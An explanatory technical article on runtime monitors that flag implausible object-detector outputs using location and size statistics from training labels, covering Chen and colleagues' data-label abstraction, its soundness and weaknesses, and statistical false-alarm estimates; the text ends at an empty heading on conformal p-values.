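# Statistical plausibility monitors for object detectors, built from training labels

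## Object detectors, their errors, and why a monitor might use training labels

An object detector is a model that takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a guess at what it contains. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and aviation researchers are trying them for finding the runway during a landing. The detectors covered here are deep neural networks, which learn from images on which people have drawn and labeled the correct boxes. They make mistakes, and once a detector is in service, nothing shows which boxes are wrong.

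A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the detector's input or output during operation and raises an alarm when either looks unsafe. Engineers can build one from the training labels, the same boxes used to train the detector. Such a monitor stores a label prior, a summary of where in the image each class of object appeared and at what size, and flags any detection that does not fit.

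### Boxes, matching and errors

A detection has three parts: a box, a class such as "car", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers set a confidence threshold and discard every box that scores below it. With a low threshold, the detector finds more objects but also produces more false detections. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) computed a threshold of 0.695 for a runway detector in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*.

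To find out how good a detector is, engineers run it on images that people have labelled and try to match each predicted box with a labelled one. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$IoU(A,B) = \dfrac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$

Suppose the labelled box is 100 pixels square and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the score is 8,000 / 12,000 ≈ 0.67. Whether this counts as an error depends partly on the chosen threshold. Most applications accept a match at 0.5, which this box passes. Dario and colleagues would reject it because they require 0.7, since landing an aircraft needs tighter localisation.

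A predicted box that matches a labelled object is a true positive. One that matches nothing is a false positive, and a labelled object that no box matches is a false negative. These counts combine different kinds of mistakes. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four: the detector misses an object, reports a ghost object, gives an object the wrong class, or gets its size wrong. Here the last kind also includes any badly placed box. A badly placed box counts twice, as a false positive and as a false negative for the object it failed to match. The important difference for a monitor is that a missed object leaves no box to inspect, while each of the other three errors leaves one.

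### Why the errors stay hidden in operation

Ordinary software monitors can often check a requirement directly. For example, a program that must keep a robot's speed below a limit can measure the speed. Cheng and colleagues point out that a perception monitor has no such measurement, because whether there is a pedestrian ahead is what the detector was supposed to establish. Labels exist for the training and test images, but not for the frames that arrive on the road. Every method of catching detector errors in operation is therefore indirect.

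The confidence score is the obvious indirect signal, and the detector already produces it, but it can be high even when the answer is wrong. Many networks produce their scores with a function called softmax, which rescales the raw outputs so that they add up to one across the known classes. A high score then means that one class scored far higher than the others, which can happen even when the correct class is not among them. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of the pictures were classified as a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. This is an extreme case and concerns classifiers of whole images, not detectors, but the general pattern is well known. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) notes that networks often err with high confidence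 on data unlike their training and test sets.

One response is calibration, which adjusts the scores so that, for example, nine in ten of the boxes scored 0.9 are correct. In *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) doubt that calibration can give guarantees for driving, because nobody knows the distribution of real-world driving, which varies greatly between drivers.

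Calibration does little for missed objects. A missed pedestrian may leave a weak candidate box just under the threshold, or no box to score. Researchers have built separate monitors for this problem. Rahman and colleagues describe one that compares the two views of a stereo camera and tracks objects over time. It flags a suspected miss when an object is detected in one view but not the other, or in one frame but not the next. Another monitor searches the detector's internal features for places where the detector may have missed an object.

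### What a monitor can draw on

A monitor can also be wrong. It raises a false alarm when it flags a correct detection, and it misses an error when it fails to flag a wrong one. Neither mistake is harmless. False alarms can create danger as well as annoyance, because an alarm has to trigger some reaction. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that the default reactions are to hand control back to a human driver or to brake hard. Handing back control is hazardous when there is no time for it, and braking hard may be unsafe on a motorway.

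One source of evidence for an alarm is a second sensor, such as a lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It gives an independent view of the scene but also introduces faults of its own. Ferreira and colleagues rate such cross-checks as very powerful for tasks that involve geometry, but inadequate for purely semantic tasks, which only require identifying what kind of thing is in the picture.

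A monitor can instead compare the network's internal activations, the values that its artificial neurons take on, with those it produced on the training data. The activations carry rich information, but the choice of layer makes a large difference, and Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on it. A monitor can also check detections against rules from domain knowledge. A rule might forbid an object to flicker in and out over successive frames, or might restate part of the highway code as a logical formula. Writing these rules takes expertise and has to be done again for each application. The flicker rule also uses earlier frames, which are a separate source of evidence, but comparing frames doesn't reveal a mistake that the detector makes in every frame.

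The reasons for using training labels are largely practical. The labels already exist, because the project needed them to train the detector. The monitor checks only the detector's output, so it works on a closed product from a supplier, and an engineer can replace the network without rebuilding the monitor as long as the camera and the classes stay the same. Engineers can also understand the reason for an alarm, such as "no training image had a pedestrian here", and look it up in the labels and dispute it. That is hard to do when an alarm is based on the activation of a neuron inside the network.

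Chen and colleagues open with an example of this. They divide the image into a fixed grid of regions and show two consecutive frames from a street. In the second frame, the detector reports a pedestrian in a region where the training data never had one, and the monitor raises an alarm. The detector also changes an object's class to motorcycle between the two frames. A companion check, which compares frames and needs no label prior, detects that change. The check that flags the pedestrian uses a stored dictionary of regions and sizes for each class.

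The alarm about the pedestrian is evidence of an error but not proof, because real people sometimes stand where nobody stood in the training images. The monitor can miss errors too, since a ghost pedestrian of the right height on the pavement passes the check. It is also less independent of the detector than it first looks, because both are built from the same labelled images. If those images contain no pedestrians at the left edge, the detector has had no examples to learn from there, and the monitor will raise an alarm about every pedestrian the detector does find there. These alarms may be a useful warning that the training images did not cover the situation, but they are still false alarms when the pedestrians are real.

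### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort runtime monitors into three groups, according to the threat each addresses.

- Monitors of operating conditions check whether the system is being used as its designers intended. The technical name for those conditions is the operational design domain. For runway detection, such a monitor can compare the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted landing approach.
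- Out-of-distribution monitors look for inputs unlike the training data, for instance images of unusual brightness.
- Out-of-model-scope monitors look for signs that the model has actually got something wrong.

The last two are easy to confuse, and Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, supply the definitions that separate them. Let $f$ be the model and $\Omega(x)$ the true answer for an input $x$. The scope of the model is the set of inputs on which it is right:

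$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$

An ideal out-of-model-scope monitor raises an alarm exactly when $x$ is outside $D_f$. An ideal out-of-distribution monitor raises an alarm whenever $x$ comes from a different distribution than the training data. This second definition does not depend on $f$, so the monitor would raise the same alarms for a good model and a bad one.

The two ideals differ in both directions, because a classifier can be right about images outside the training distribution and wrong about images within it. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of small photographs that was right on 93.7 per cent of unaltered test images. Accuracy fell to 80.4 per cent when they doubled the brightness and to 37.9 per cent when they quadrupled it. There is no obvious point at which the images become "out of distribution". If a monitor rejects the images at twice the original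 brightness, it discards about four correct answers among them for every wrong one it stops. If it accepts the unaltered images, it lets through the classifier's errors on them, which affect about one image in sixteen. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that even the training set often contains examples that the trained classifier gets wrong.

Checks on a detector's output belong with the out-of-model-scope monitors. Dario and colleagues include in this category every monitor that examines what the model produces, whether in its inner layers or at its output, and they list Chen and colleagues' monitor among the methods that test predictions for consistency. A label prior belongs here because it checks the detector's answer rather than the image and is meant to find wrong answers, even though it does this by comparing detections with the training data. Guérin and colleagues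 would say that "out-of-model-scope" and "out-of-distribution" name ways of evaluating a monitor, and that the same monitor could be scored under either. Out-of-model-scope scoring is the one that matters for safety, and it counts an alarm about a correct detection as a false alarm, however unusual the scene.

The meaning of "out of model scope" is not fully settled. Guérin and colleagues earlier used the term for an input on which the given model is wrong, and that is the sense that suits object detectors here. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it more narrowly, for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the network's prediction relies. A check on output boxes would fall outside that narrower definition.

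### From scene context to label priors

The idea that place and size help to identify an object is much older than the monitors. Hanson and Riseman's VISIONS system of 1978 already used hand-written if-then rules to test whether hypotheses about the objects in a scene were consistent with one another. Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, replaced the rules with statistics learned from images (Torralba published a journal version in 2003). They wrote the probability of an object, given the surrounding scene $v_C$, as a product of three factors:

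$P(\sigma, x, o \mid v_C) = P(\sigma \mid x, o, v_C)\; P(x \mid o, v_C)\; P(o \mid v_C)$

From right to left, the factors describe which classes $o$ are likely in the scene, where an object of that class tends to be ($x$), and what size $\sigma$ it tends to have there. A label prior keeps the place and size factors but ignores the scene. It is therefore the same for a motorway as for a car park, which makes it simple but rather coarse.

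Place and size go together for a geometric reason, which Hoiem, Efros and Hebert (2008), in *Putting Objects in Perspective*, an extension of their 2006 conference paper, worked out for objects that stand on flat ground. If the camera is at height $y_c$, the horizon is at $v_0$ in the image and the object's base is at $v$, then an object of real height $y$ has an image height of roughly

$h \approx y\,\dfrac{v_0 - v}{y_c}$

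If a camera is 1.67 metres above the ground, the most likely height in their photographs, a 1.7-metre adult whose feet are a fifth of the image height below the horizon should also be about a fifth of the image tall. A detected pedestrian half that size with its feet in the same place would have to be 85 centimetres tall, so the detector has either found a small child or made a mistake.

Most detectors of the time treated every position and size as equally likely. Hoiem and colleagues combined one of the best with estimates of the viewpoint and of the surfaces in the scene. At one false positive per image, the share of pedestrians found rose from 57 to 66 per cent and the share of cars from 45 to 50. The method usually removed boxes that made no geometric sense, such as ones above the horizon. It also produced false pedestrians in places where a pedestrian could plausibly have been, and it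 lost a real pedestrian who looked too tall because he was standing on a step.

One of their control experiments matters more for label priors than the main result. When they replaced the full scene model with a plain prior on position and size, detection rates fell by 5 percentage points for cars and 8 for pedestrians, to about 45 and 58 per cent, hardly better than the detector alone. The test photographs came from many viewpoints, which weakens the relation between an object's position and its size. A camera fixed to a car keeps nearly the same height and tilt, so the relation should be much tighter there. The result is still a reason to expect little from a label prior wherever the viewpoint varies.

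All of this work aimed at better detections. The idea of raising alarms came from formal methods, the branch of computer science that tries to prove properties of programs. In 2018 Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka took one layer of a trained network and recorded which neurons were on and which were off for every training image. At run time, any pattern not in the record raised an alarm. Other researchers instead stored the smallest and largest value of each neuron, which define a box around everything seen in training. Both records are abstractions, coarse summaries that are certain to contain all the data they summarise. No training image can therefore set off an alarm, but a coarse summary may also accept values that never occurred in training.

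These monitors depend on the particular network they were built for. Chen and colleagues, again including Chih-Hong Cheng, kept the enclosing summary but used it to store the regions and sizes of the labelled objects, so their monitor doesn't need access to the network's internals.

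## How a monitor is built from labelled locations and sizes

Chen and colleagues call their dictionary of regions and sizes a data-label abstraction. For each region where a class was labelled, it holds the smallest and largest size labelled there. It can also cover short sequences of frames, and most of the notation is for handling these sequences.

### Regions and traces

An object belongs to the region that holds the centre of its box, even if most of the box lies elsewhere. Each label has a class, a centre point and a size. The size is a single number, and the paper does not specify whether it is the height, width or area of the box. Area would be a poor choice for pedestrians, because a box lying on its side has the same area as an upright one.

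In a video, one object usually has labels in several consecutive frames. The list of its centre points and sizes is its trace. Replacing each centre point with its region gives a region-based trace, and a stretch of λ frames from it is a λ-trace. A 1-trace describes one box in one frame, and a 2-trace describes the object's position and size in two consecutive frames. Because objects enter and leave the image, a trace uses the special state $(\bot, -1)$ for any frame in which the object is absent, where $\bot$ means "no region" and −1 is a dummy size.

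Chen and colleagues explain the construction with three consecutive images, each divided into six regions. The sizes have no unit.

- A hatchback starts in $r_3$ with size 2.7, moves to $r_6$ with size 3, and stays there with size 2.8.
- A big car is absent at first, then appears in $r_3$ with size 2.8 and moves to $r_6$ with size 2.9.
- A small car is also absent at first, then appears in $r_2$ with size 2 and moves to $r_5$ with size 3.
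- A truck starts in $r_2$ with size 3, moves to $r_5$ with size 3.5, and has left by the third image.

Three images contain two consecutive pairs, so each vehicle gives two 2-traces. That makes six for the class "car" and two for "truck".

### Building the dictionary

Each class $k$ has its own dictionary $D_k$. An entry is a sequence of λ regions with a size interval $[l, u]$ for each step. A trace is strongly included in the dictionary if some entry has the same regions in the same order and every size in the trace lies within the corresponding interval. It is weakly included if at least one entry has the same sequence of regions, but none of those entries has intervals that contain all the trace's sizes.

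The algorithm takes the training traces one at a time. If the sequence of regions is new, it adds an entry in which each interval contains a single value, so that a size of 5 becomes [5, 5]. If the trace is weakly included, the algorithm stretches the intervals of the matching entry just far enough to take in the new sizes:

$l \leftarrow \min(l, s), \qquad u \leftarrow \max(u, s)$

A trace that the dictionary already covers should change nothing. The six car traces produce the following dictionary.

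| Training trace | Effect | Entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Big car: $\bot$, then $r_3$ at 2.8 | new entry | $\bot$ [−1, −1], $r_3$ [2.8, 2.8] |
| Big car: $r_3$ at 2.8, then $r_6$ at 2.9 | new entry | $r_3$ [2.8, 2.8], $r_6$ [2.9, 2.9] |
| Hatchback: $r_3$ at 2.7, then $r_6$ at 3 | stretches the entry above | $r_3$ [2.7, 2.8], $r_6$ [2.9, 3] |
| Hatchback: $r_6$ at 3, then $r_6$ at 2.8 | new entry | $r_6$ [3, 3], $r_6$ [2.8, 2.8] |
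| Small car: $\bot$, then $r_2$ at 2 | new entry | $\bot$ [−1, −1], $r_2$ [2, 2] |
| Small car: $r_2$ at 2, then $r_5$ at 3 | new entry | $r_2$ [2, 2], $r_5$ [3, 3] |

The six traces produce five entries. The stretched entry already accepts combinations of sizes that the labels did not contain. A car that measures 2.8 in $r_3$ and 3 in $r_6$ would pass, although the big car grew only to 2.9 and the hatchback started at 2.7.

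The printed algorithm does not quite match the definitions. Line 4 adds a new entry whenever the dictionary is empty or the trace is not weakly included. But a strongly included trace is by definition not weakly included, so line 4 also adds traces that the dictionary already covers. Line 8 should skip these traces, but it has no effect because every trace that reaches it is weakly included. The car example does not reveal the problem because none of its six traces is already covered when the algorithm reaches it. The accompanying text mentions updates only for new and weakly included traces, so the algorithm is clearly meant to skip those already covered.

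With λ = 1, the setting that Chen and colleagues used for their location and size checks, the slip only wastes memory, because the extra intervals always overlap the old ones and together they still run from the smallest size to the largest. With λ = 2, it can change whether a detection raises an alarm. Suppose another car measures 2.75 in $r_3$ and 2.95 in $r_6$. The dictionary already covers it, but the printed algorithm adds it as a second entry for the same pair of regions. The next car measures 2.9 in $r_3$ and 2.95 in $r_6$. Neither entry covers it, and the algorithm does not specify which one to stretch. A later detection that measures 2.85 in $r_3$ and 3 in $r_6$ passes if the algorithm stretched the older entry, but raises an alarm if it stretched the newer one.

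In both cases every training trace is still inside some entry, so the guarantee that Chen and colleagues claim for the monitor still holds. The fix is to test for strong inclusion first. Each sequence of regions then has exactly one entry, which holds the smallest and largest size at each step, and the order of the labels no longer matters.

### Three verdicts

In operation, the monitor looks up each detected object in the dictionary for the class the detector assigned it, and raises an alarm if the trace is not strongly included. Chen and colleagues distinguish three verdicts.

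**Abnormal size** means that the regions match an entry but a size does not. In the test trace, a car has size 2.8 in $r_3$ and 3.2 in $r_6$, but the entry for these regions allows at most 3 in $r_6$.

**Abnormal location** means that no entry has this sequence of regions. The paper's example is a truck that moves from $r_2$ to $r_4$, a region where no truck appears in the training data.

**Abnormal loss** is the special case in which the unknown sequence ends in $\bot$. The paper gives no test trace for it, but one can be built from the truck's labels. The training truck left the image from $r_5$, so disappearing from $r_5$ is normal, while disappearing from $r_2$ is an abnormal loss.

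Chen and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that all states before the last one are normal, so the monitor can attribute an error to the wrong frame. If the detector reports a truck that isn't there in $r_2$ and correctly drops it in the next frame, the monitor reports an abnormal loss, even though the error was in the earlier frame. Any λ above 1 also requires a tracker to match boxes that show the same object in different frames.

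### Choosing the grid and the length of the history

For KITTI, a public collection of street scenes filmed from a car, Chen and colleagues divided each image of 1242 × 375 pixels into 9 × 6 = 54 regions, each 138 pixels wide and 62.5 high. They write that the monitor's precision depends heavily on region size and that 54 regions struck a good balance between speed and detection, but they report no results for other grids.

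The flat-ground formula of Hoiem and colleagues roughly shows what a grid this coarse can catch. With a camera 1.67 metres up, a 1.7-metre adult whose box is centred $c$ pixels below the horizon is about $2.07c$ pixels tall. In a region that starts at the horizon, $c$ runs from 0 to 62.5, so correct labels can have any height up to about 130 pixels. In the next region down, correct heights run from about 130 to 260 pixels. The size check is therefore very weak just below the horizon, where a ghost pedestrian of almost any height under 130 pixels would pass. Halving the height of the regions would split the first range at about 65 pixels, but each region would then have fewer labels, and more real pedestrians would appear in regions with no labels.

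The size intervals have a similar weakness at the left and right edges of the image. A car entering from the side first appears as a sliver and then grows to its full width. If size means width or area, the interval there soon covers almost every size. The method in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026), which looks for objects of unknown classes, compares a detected box only with known-class boxes of the same size and the same contact with the image border. A small or cut-off box is then not suspicious in itself. The evidence comes from the detector's internal features, which a monitor of a closed product cannot access. Separate intervals for boxes that touch the border would give a label prior part of the same benefit.

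A longer history makes the check stricter but leaves fewer training examples of each sequence. With λ = 2, there are 54 × 54 = 2,916 ordered pairs of regions for each class, or 3,024 counting arrivals and departures. Most of the pairs never occur, because objects rarely jump across the image between two frames. If an object can only stay where it is or move to a neighbouring region, 400 pairs remain. A detection that produces one of the other 2,500 or so is very suspicious, and a monitor with λ = 1 cannot detect it. But the training data must then include examples of all 400 plausible pairs for every class, since any real movement missing from the labels can cause a false alarm. With λ = 3, there are about 3,100 plausible sequences. Chen and colleagues kept λ = 1 for location and size and used the equivalent of λ = 2 only for lost objects.

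An object whose centre lies a pixel or two from a border between regions may fall on the other side the next time, in a region with no entry in the dictionary. Chen and colleagues suggest shifting each training centre by a small distance δ in all directions and adding every resulting trace. If a car's centre is close to the top-right corner of $r_3$, where $r_2$, $r_5$ and $r_6$ meet it, the dictionary gains three more traces, one starting in each of those regions. They leave out the technical details and do not test how much this helps.

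Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, built small disturbances into a related monitor, which checks a network's internal activations. On a laboratory race track, false alarms fell from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent, while the monitor detected unfamiliar scenes, such as darkness or ice on the track, about as often as before. It is not known whether shifting box centres would bring a similar gain. The shifts also don't help with sizes, because a box slightly larger than the largest label still raises an alarm unless the engineer adds a margin at both ends of each interval, as Cheng and colleagues describe for monitors of neuron values.

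### What "sound" means here

Chen and colleagues present soundness as the main advantage of their approach over methods that rely on confidence scores. They write that "abstraction soundly aggregates all valuations that are considered legal". The legal valuations are those in the training labels. If $\mathcal{T}_{\lambda,k}$ is the set of training traces for class $k$, soundness means

$\mathcal{T}_{\lambda,k} \subseteq \{\text{traces that } D_k \text{ accepts}\}$

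so no training label can raise an alarm. Read the other way round, an alarm proves that this exact trace was not in the training data. Cheng argues that a guarantee of this kind is useful for certification because it is easy to understand. It also needs no assumption about how sizes are distributed. A rule that rejects everything more than three standard deviations from the mean works as advertised only if the sizes follow roughly the right curve, whereas the smallest and largest value enclose the data whatever its shape.

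The guarantee covers only labels, but in operation the monitor checks detections. A detected box with the same centre as the label but twice the area has an intersection over union of 0.5, which most applications accept as correct. If the label was the largest in its region, that detection raises an alarm, even on a training image.

More importantly, a sound monitor can still pass boxes that are wrong. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) make this point in *Outside the Box* about their monitor of neuron values, where a point outside the enclosure is certainly new but a point inside it may or may not belong there. The same is true of a label prior. Chen and colleagues' monitor caught a traffic light that the detector had classified as a van, because no van label in that region was so small. If the object had been as large as a van, it would have passed. A car misclassified as a van will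 often pass too, since the two drive in the same lanes and their sizes overlap.

With λ = 1, the monitor cannot flag a missed object, because there is no box to look up. A longer history helps only if the detector found the object in at least one of its frames.

A dictionary that accepts every region and every size would be sound but useless, because it would never give a warning. Cheng found that some of his monitors came close to this, raising no false alarms but giving hardly any warnings.

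Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, call the part of an enclosure that contains no training values "white space". To reduce it, they sort the training values into clusters and enclose each cluster separately. The monitor stays sound because every training value is still inside some enclosure, and values that fall in the gaps between clusters now raise alarms. They use k-means, a standard clustering method, and leave open which method works best.

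Clustering would also help against bad labels, which the plain dictionary does not guard against. Suppose a region has 1,000 pedestrian labels between 60 and 90 pixels tall, and an annotator then mislabels a 400-pixel-tall van as a pedestrian. The interval becomes [60, 400], and later correct labels cannot shrink it because the algorithm only widens intervals. The monitor would then accept a falsely detected pedestrian 300 pixels tall. The dictionary does not record which label set each bound, so an engineer who notices the odd interval has to search the labels for the cause. With clustering, the van would probably get its own small enclosure, and heights between 90 and 400 pixels would still raise alarms. Discarding the most extreme labels would also work, but the monitor would no longer be sound because some training labels would raise alarms.

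A single bad label is enough to spoil a dictionary entry, and bad labels are common enough to matter. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators label the KITTI training images again and compared the results with the 39,597 original labels. Even under their stricter criteria, which count only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, 2,174 boxes were badly placed and 479 had the wrong class. With seven classes and 54 regions, a dictionary with λ = 1 has at most 378 entries, so there is more than one wrong class label per entry on average. These errors will not be spread evenly, though, and a van labelled as a car does no damage if its size is ordinary for a car.

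Missing labels have the opposite effect. They may leave gaps in the dictionary, and a correct detection that falls into a gap raises a false alarm. Under the looser criteria, Penquitt and colleagues counted 22,710 visible objects without a label in KITTI, though many were in areas that the original annotators had deliberately marked "don't care". Most of the unlabelled objects were small, partly hidden or in dense groups.

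### Real objects that look implausible

The dictionary cannot be used to distinguish mistaken detections from correct but rare ones, and the rare cases include some of the most dangerous. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the software that predicted where people would go gave a pedestrian an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". That assumption was in the path prediction, not in a label prior, but a dictionary built from drives on which everyone kept to pavements and crossings would have the same gap. It would classify the location of a correctly detected person in the middle of the road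 as abnormal.

Collecting more labels reduces false alarms about rare pedestrians, but it also makes the monitor miss more errors, so the engineer has to choose which to reduce. Henzinger and colleagues treat false alarms in general as a sign of missing data, because an enclosure that further training data no longer enlarges raises only justified alarms. For a label prior, this works up to a point. More labels can only make the dictionary accept more, and people can stand almost anywhere on the ground. A dictionary built from every real pedestrian position would probably accept any geometrically possible pedestrian. It would still catch a pedestrian floating above the horizon, but not a ghost detection on the road.

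A changed camera makes even ordinary objects look wrong. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, studied detectors that estimate an object's position in three dimensions from a single camera, at heights from that of a small delivery robot to that of a truck. If the camera moves up by $\Delta H$, a point at distance $z$ moves down the image by

$\dfrac{f\,\Delta H}{z}$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The distance to the object stays the same, and so does its height in the image.

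Raising the camera moves a pedestrian's box down in the image but does not change its height, so a label prior can treat a correct detection as abnormal. For example, with a focal length of 700 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult 10 metres away is 119 pixels tall in the image. With the camera at 1.67 metres, the centre of the box is 57 pixels below the horizon, in a region where heights up to 130 pixels are normal. Raising the camera by 0.76 metres, the largest increase that Kumar and colleagues tested, moves the centre down by 53 pixels into the next region. If all the pedestrians in training were 1.7-metre adults, the heights in that region start at about 130 pixels, so the monitor reports an abnormal size. Shifting the whole grid down would not solve this, because the same camera change moves an adult at 40 metres by only 13 pixels.

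Some of these alarms may be useful, since moving the camera can also make the detector less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues raised the camera by this amount in simulation, one detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell from 76 to 41 per cent. Most of the loss came from wrong distance estimates, though, and a detector that only draws boxes on the image does not need to estimate distance. Adding labels from the new camera to the old dictionary would stop the false alarms by widening every interval for both cameras. A separate dictionary for each mounting avoids that but needs labels from each, and Kumar and colleagues consider it impractical to collect and label data for every height.

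Another reply is to store positions and sizes in the physical world instead of the image. Chen and colleagues note that their definitions carry over to three dimensions. For a level camera at height $H$ above flat ground, an object whose base is $d$ pixels below the horizon is at distance $fH/d$, and if it is $h$ pixels tall in the image, its real height is

$y = \dfrac{hH}{d}$

With the raised camera, the adult's feet are 170 pixels below the horizon, and the formula correctly gives 119 × 2.43 / 170 ≈ 1.7 metres. The size check no longer depends on how the camera is mounted, so all pedestrians can share one interval of plausible heights. Estimating that interval takes far less data than estimating one for each region.

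The calculation needs visible feet, flat ground and an accurate horizon. A tilt of one degree moves the horizon by about 12 pixels, which changes the computed height of an adult 40 metres away to 2.9 or 1.2 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. Kumar and colleagues found that distances computed from the ground were not good enough on their own, and averaged them with the network's estimates. Physical coordinates don't solve the problem of rare positions either, because a pedestrian in the middle of the road is just as unusual in metres as in pixels.

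Chen and colleagues describe their monitor both as reporting abnormal situations and as filtering out wrong results, but these are different ways to handle an implausible detection. If the system deletes the box, it removes a person in an unexpected place from the planner's input. If the monitor only raises an alarm and leaves the box in place, the planner can still brake for the person while another sensor checks the detection. This is the safer design, but waiting for the check before braking also carries a risk. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the Uber car held back its planned braking for one second whenever it detected an emergency, so that it could verify the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had introduced the delay because it was worried about false alarms. At 45 miles per hour, the car covers about 20 metres in that second.

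## Turning label counts into probabilities

A lookup in Chen and colleagues' dictionary checks only whether the training labels cover the box. A region with one pedestrian label is treated the same as a region with a thousand, and a box one pixel taller than the tallest label raises the same alarm as a box five times as tall as that label. A statistical version of the label prior keeps the counts, so the engineer can rank alarms by how unusual the box is and choose a false-alarm rate in advance.

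### How often a correct box falls outside the range

Suppose a region has $n$ labels of one class, all of different sizes, and the detector correctly finds a new object there. Assume that the sizes are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ sizes is equally likely. The new size is then equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest. It falls outside the interval only if it is the smallest or the largest of all, so

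$P(\text{outside}) = \dfrac{2}{n+1}$

With 19 labels, the dictionary raises a false alarm on about 10 per cent of correct boxes in that region, and with 199 labels on about 1 per cent. These rates hold for any distribution of sizes. Ties lower them, because a box exactly as large as the largest label still passes. Inaccurate box edges raise the rates by making detected sizes vary more than labelled ones.

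We can similarly estimate the false-alarm rate of the whole dictionary by deleting one label at a time and checking whether a dictionary built from the remaining labels would still accept it. In each entry, only the smallest and largest labels fail. With $K$ entries and $N$ labels, the estimated rate is therefore at most $2K/N$, however unevenly the labels are spread across entries. If KITTI's 39,597 labels filled all 378 possible entries, this limit would be 1.9 per cent. Halving the width and height of every region would allow four times as many entries and raise the limit to 7.6 per cent.

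Deleting labels also shows how often a correct box will land in a region where its class has no labels at all. This happens to a deleted label exactly when it was the only one of its class in its region. If $N_1$ regions hold a single label of the class and the class has $n$ labels in total, then

$P(\text{new region}) \approx \dfrac{N_1}{n}$

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates the probability that the next label will fall in a region that has none so far. It divides the number of regions with exactly one label by the total number of labels. With 2,000 cyclist labels and 12 regions that hold just one cyclist, it gives 0.6 per cent. That probability covers all the empty regions together, so the engineer still needs geometry or the counts in neighbouring regions to distinguish a stretch of road where no cyclist happened to ride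 from a patch of sky.

### Many frames of one object

Labels from video violate the assumption behind these formulas. Suppose the 200 car labels in a region come from four parked cars, each labelled in 50 frames while the recording car waited at a traffic light. The formula gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for 200 labels. But each parked car stays nearly the same size throughout, so the interval is effectively based on four sizes, and the probability that the next car falls outside it is about 2/5, or 40 per cent.

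If the objects change size as they move, the limit on the false alarm probability still depends on the number of objects. A new object raises a false size alarm in a region only if it becomes larger, or smaller, than all $m$ earlier objects ever were there. Each event has probability $1/(m+1)$, so the probability of any size alarm about the object in that region is at most $2/(m+1)$.

The Good–Turing estimate is even less accurate, because a car that drives through a region usually leaves several labels there. Hardly any region then has exactly one label, and the estimate drops to almost zero. The engineer should instead count the objects that visited at least one region that no other object of their class visited, and divide by the total number of objects. This estimate may still be too optimistic, because cars in the same traffic jam share a street and a camera tilt. A more careful test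 leaves out one whole drive at a time, builds the dictionary from the others, and counts the false alarms on the drive left out.

### Four ways to set the limits

Suppose 19 different pedestrians in one region have these heights in pixels: 61, 64, 66, 68, 70, 71, 72, 73, 74, 75, 76, 77, 78, 79, 81, 83, 86, 90 and 140. The last height may be a labelling error or a rare case. The table shows how four methods would treat five new detections.

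| Method | 58 | 75 | 95 | 115 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest to largest, 61 to 140 | alarm | pass | pass | pass | alarm |
| Percentiles, 64 to 90 | alarm | pass | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Histogram with bins of 20 pixels | alarm | pass | pass | alarm | pass |
| Kernel density estimate | pass | pass | pass | alarm | alarm |

The percentile method here drops one label at each end, so the 140-pixel label no longer affects the limits. This also doubles the false-alarm rate to 4/20, or 20 per cent, because a new height raises an alarm if it is among the two smallest or the two largest. With more labels, the engineer could drop the same share at each end and estimate the limits far more precisely.

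The histogram counts labels in bins that start at 60, 80, 100 pixels and so on, and raises an alarm for an empty bin. It finds the gap between 90 and 140 pixels, but its results depend on where the bins start. For example, a height of 58 pixels raises an alarm although it is only three pixels from a label. A height of 150 passes because it shares a bin with the label at 140.

A kernel density estimate avoids the bin edges by placing a small bell curve over each label and adding the curves up:

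$\hat f(x) = \dfrac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi\!\left(\dfrac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal curve and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. With a bandwidth of 5 pixels, the density is 0.042 at a height of 75, 0.008 at 58, 0.004 at 95, 0.0006 at 150 and nearly zero at 115. The table uses a cutoff of 0.001, which rejects 115 and 150. This looks like the most sensible result of the four, but it depends on the bandwidth, and at 15 pixels both heights would pass. Fixy, a tool that searches recorded data for labelling errors, also ranks boxes by learned probabilities.

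### Conformal p-values

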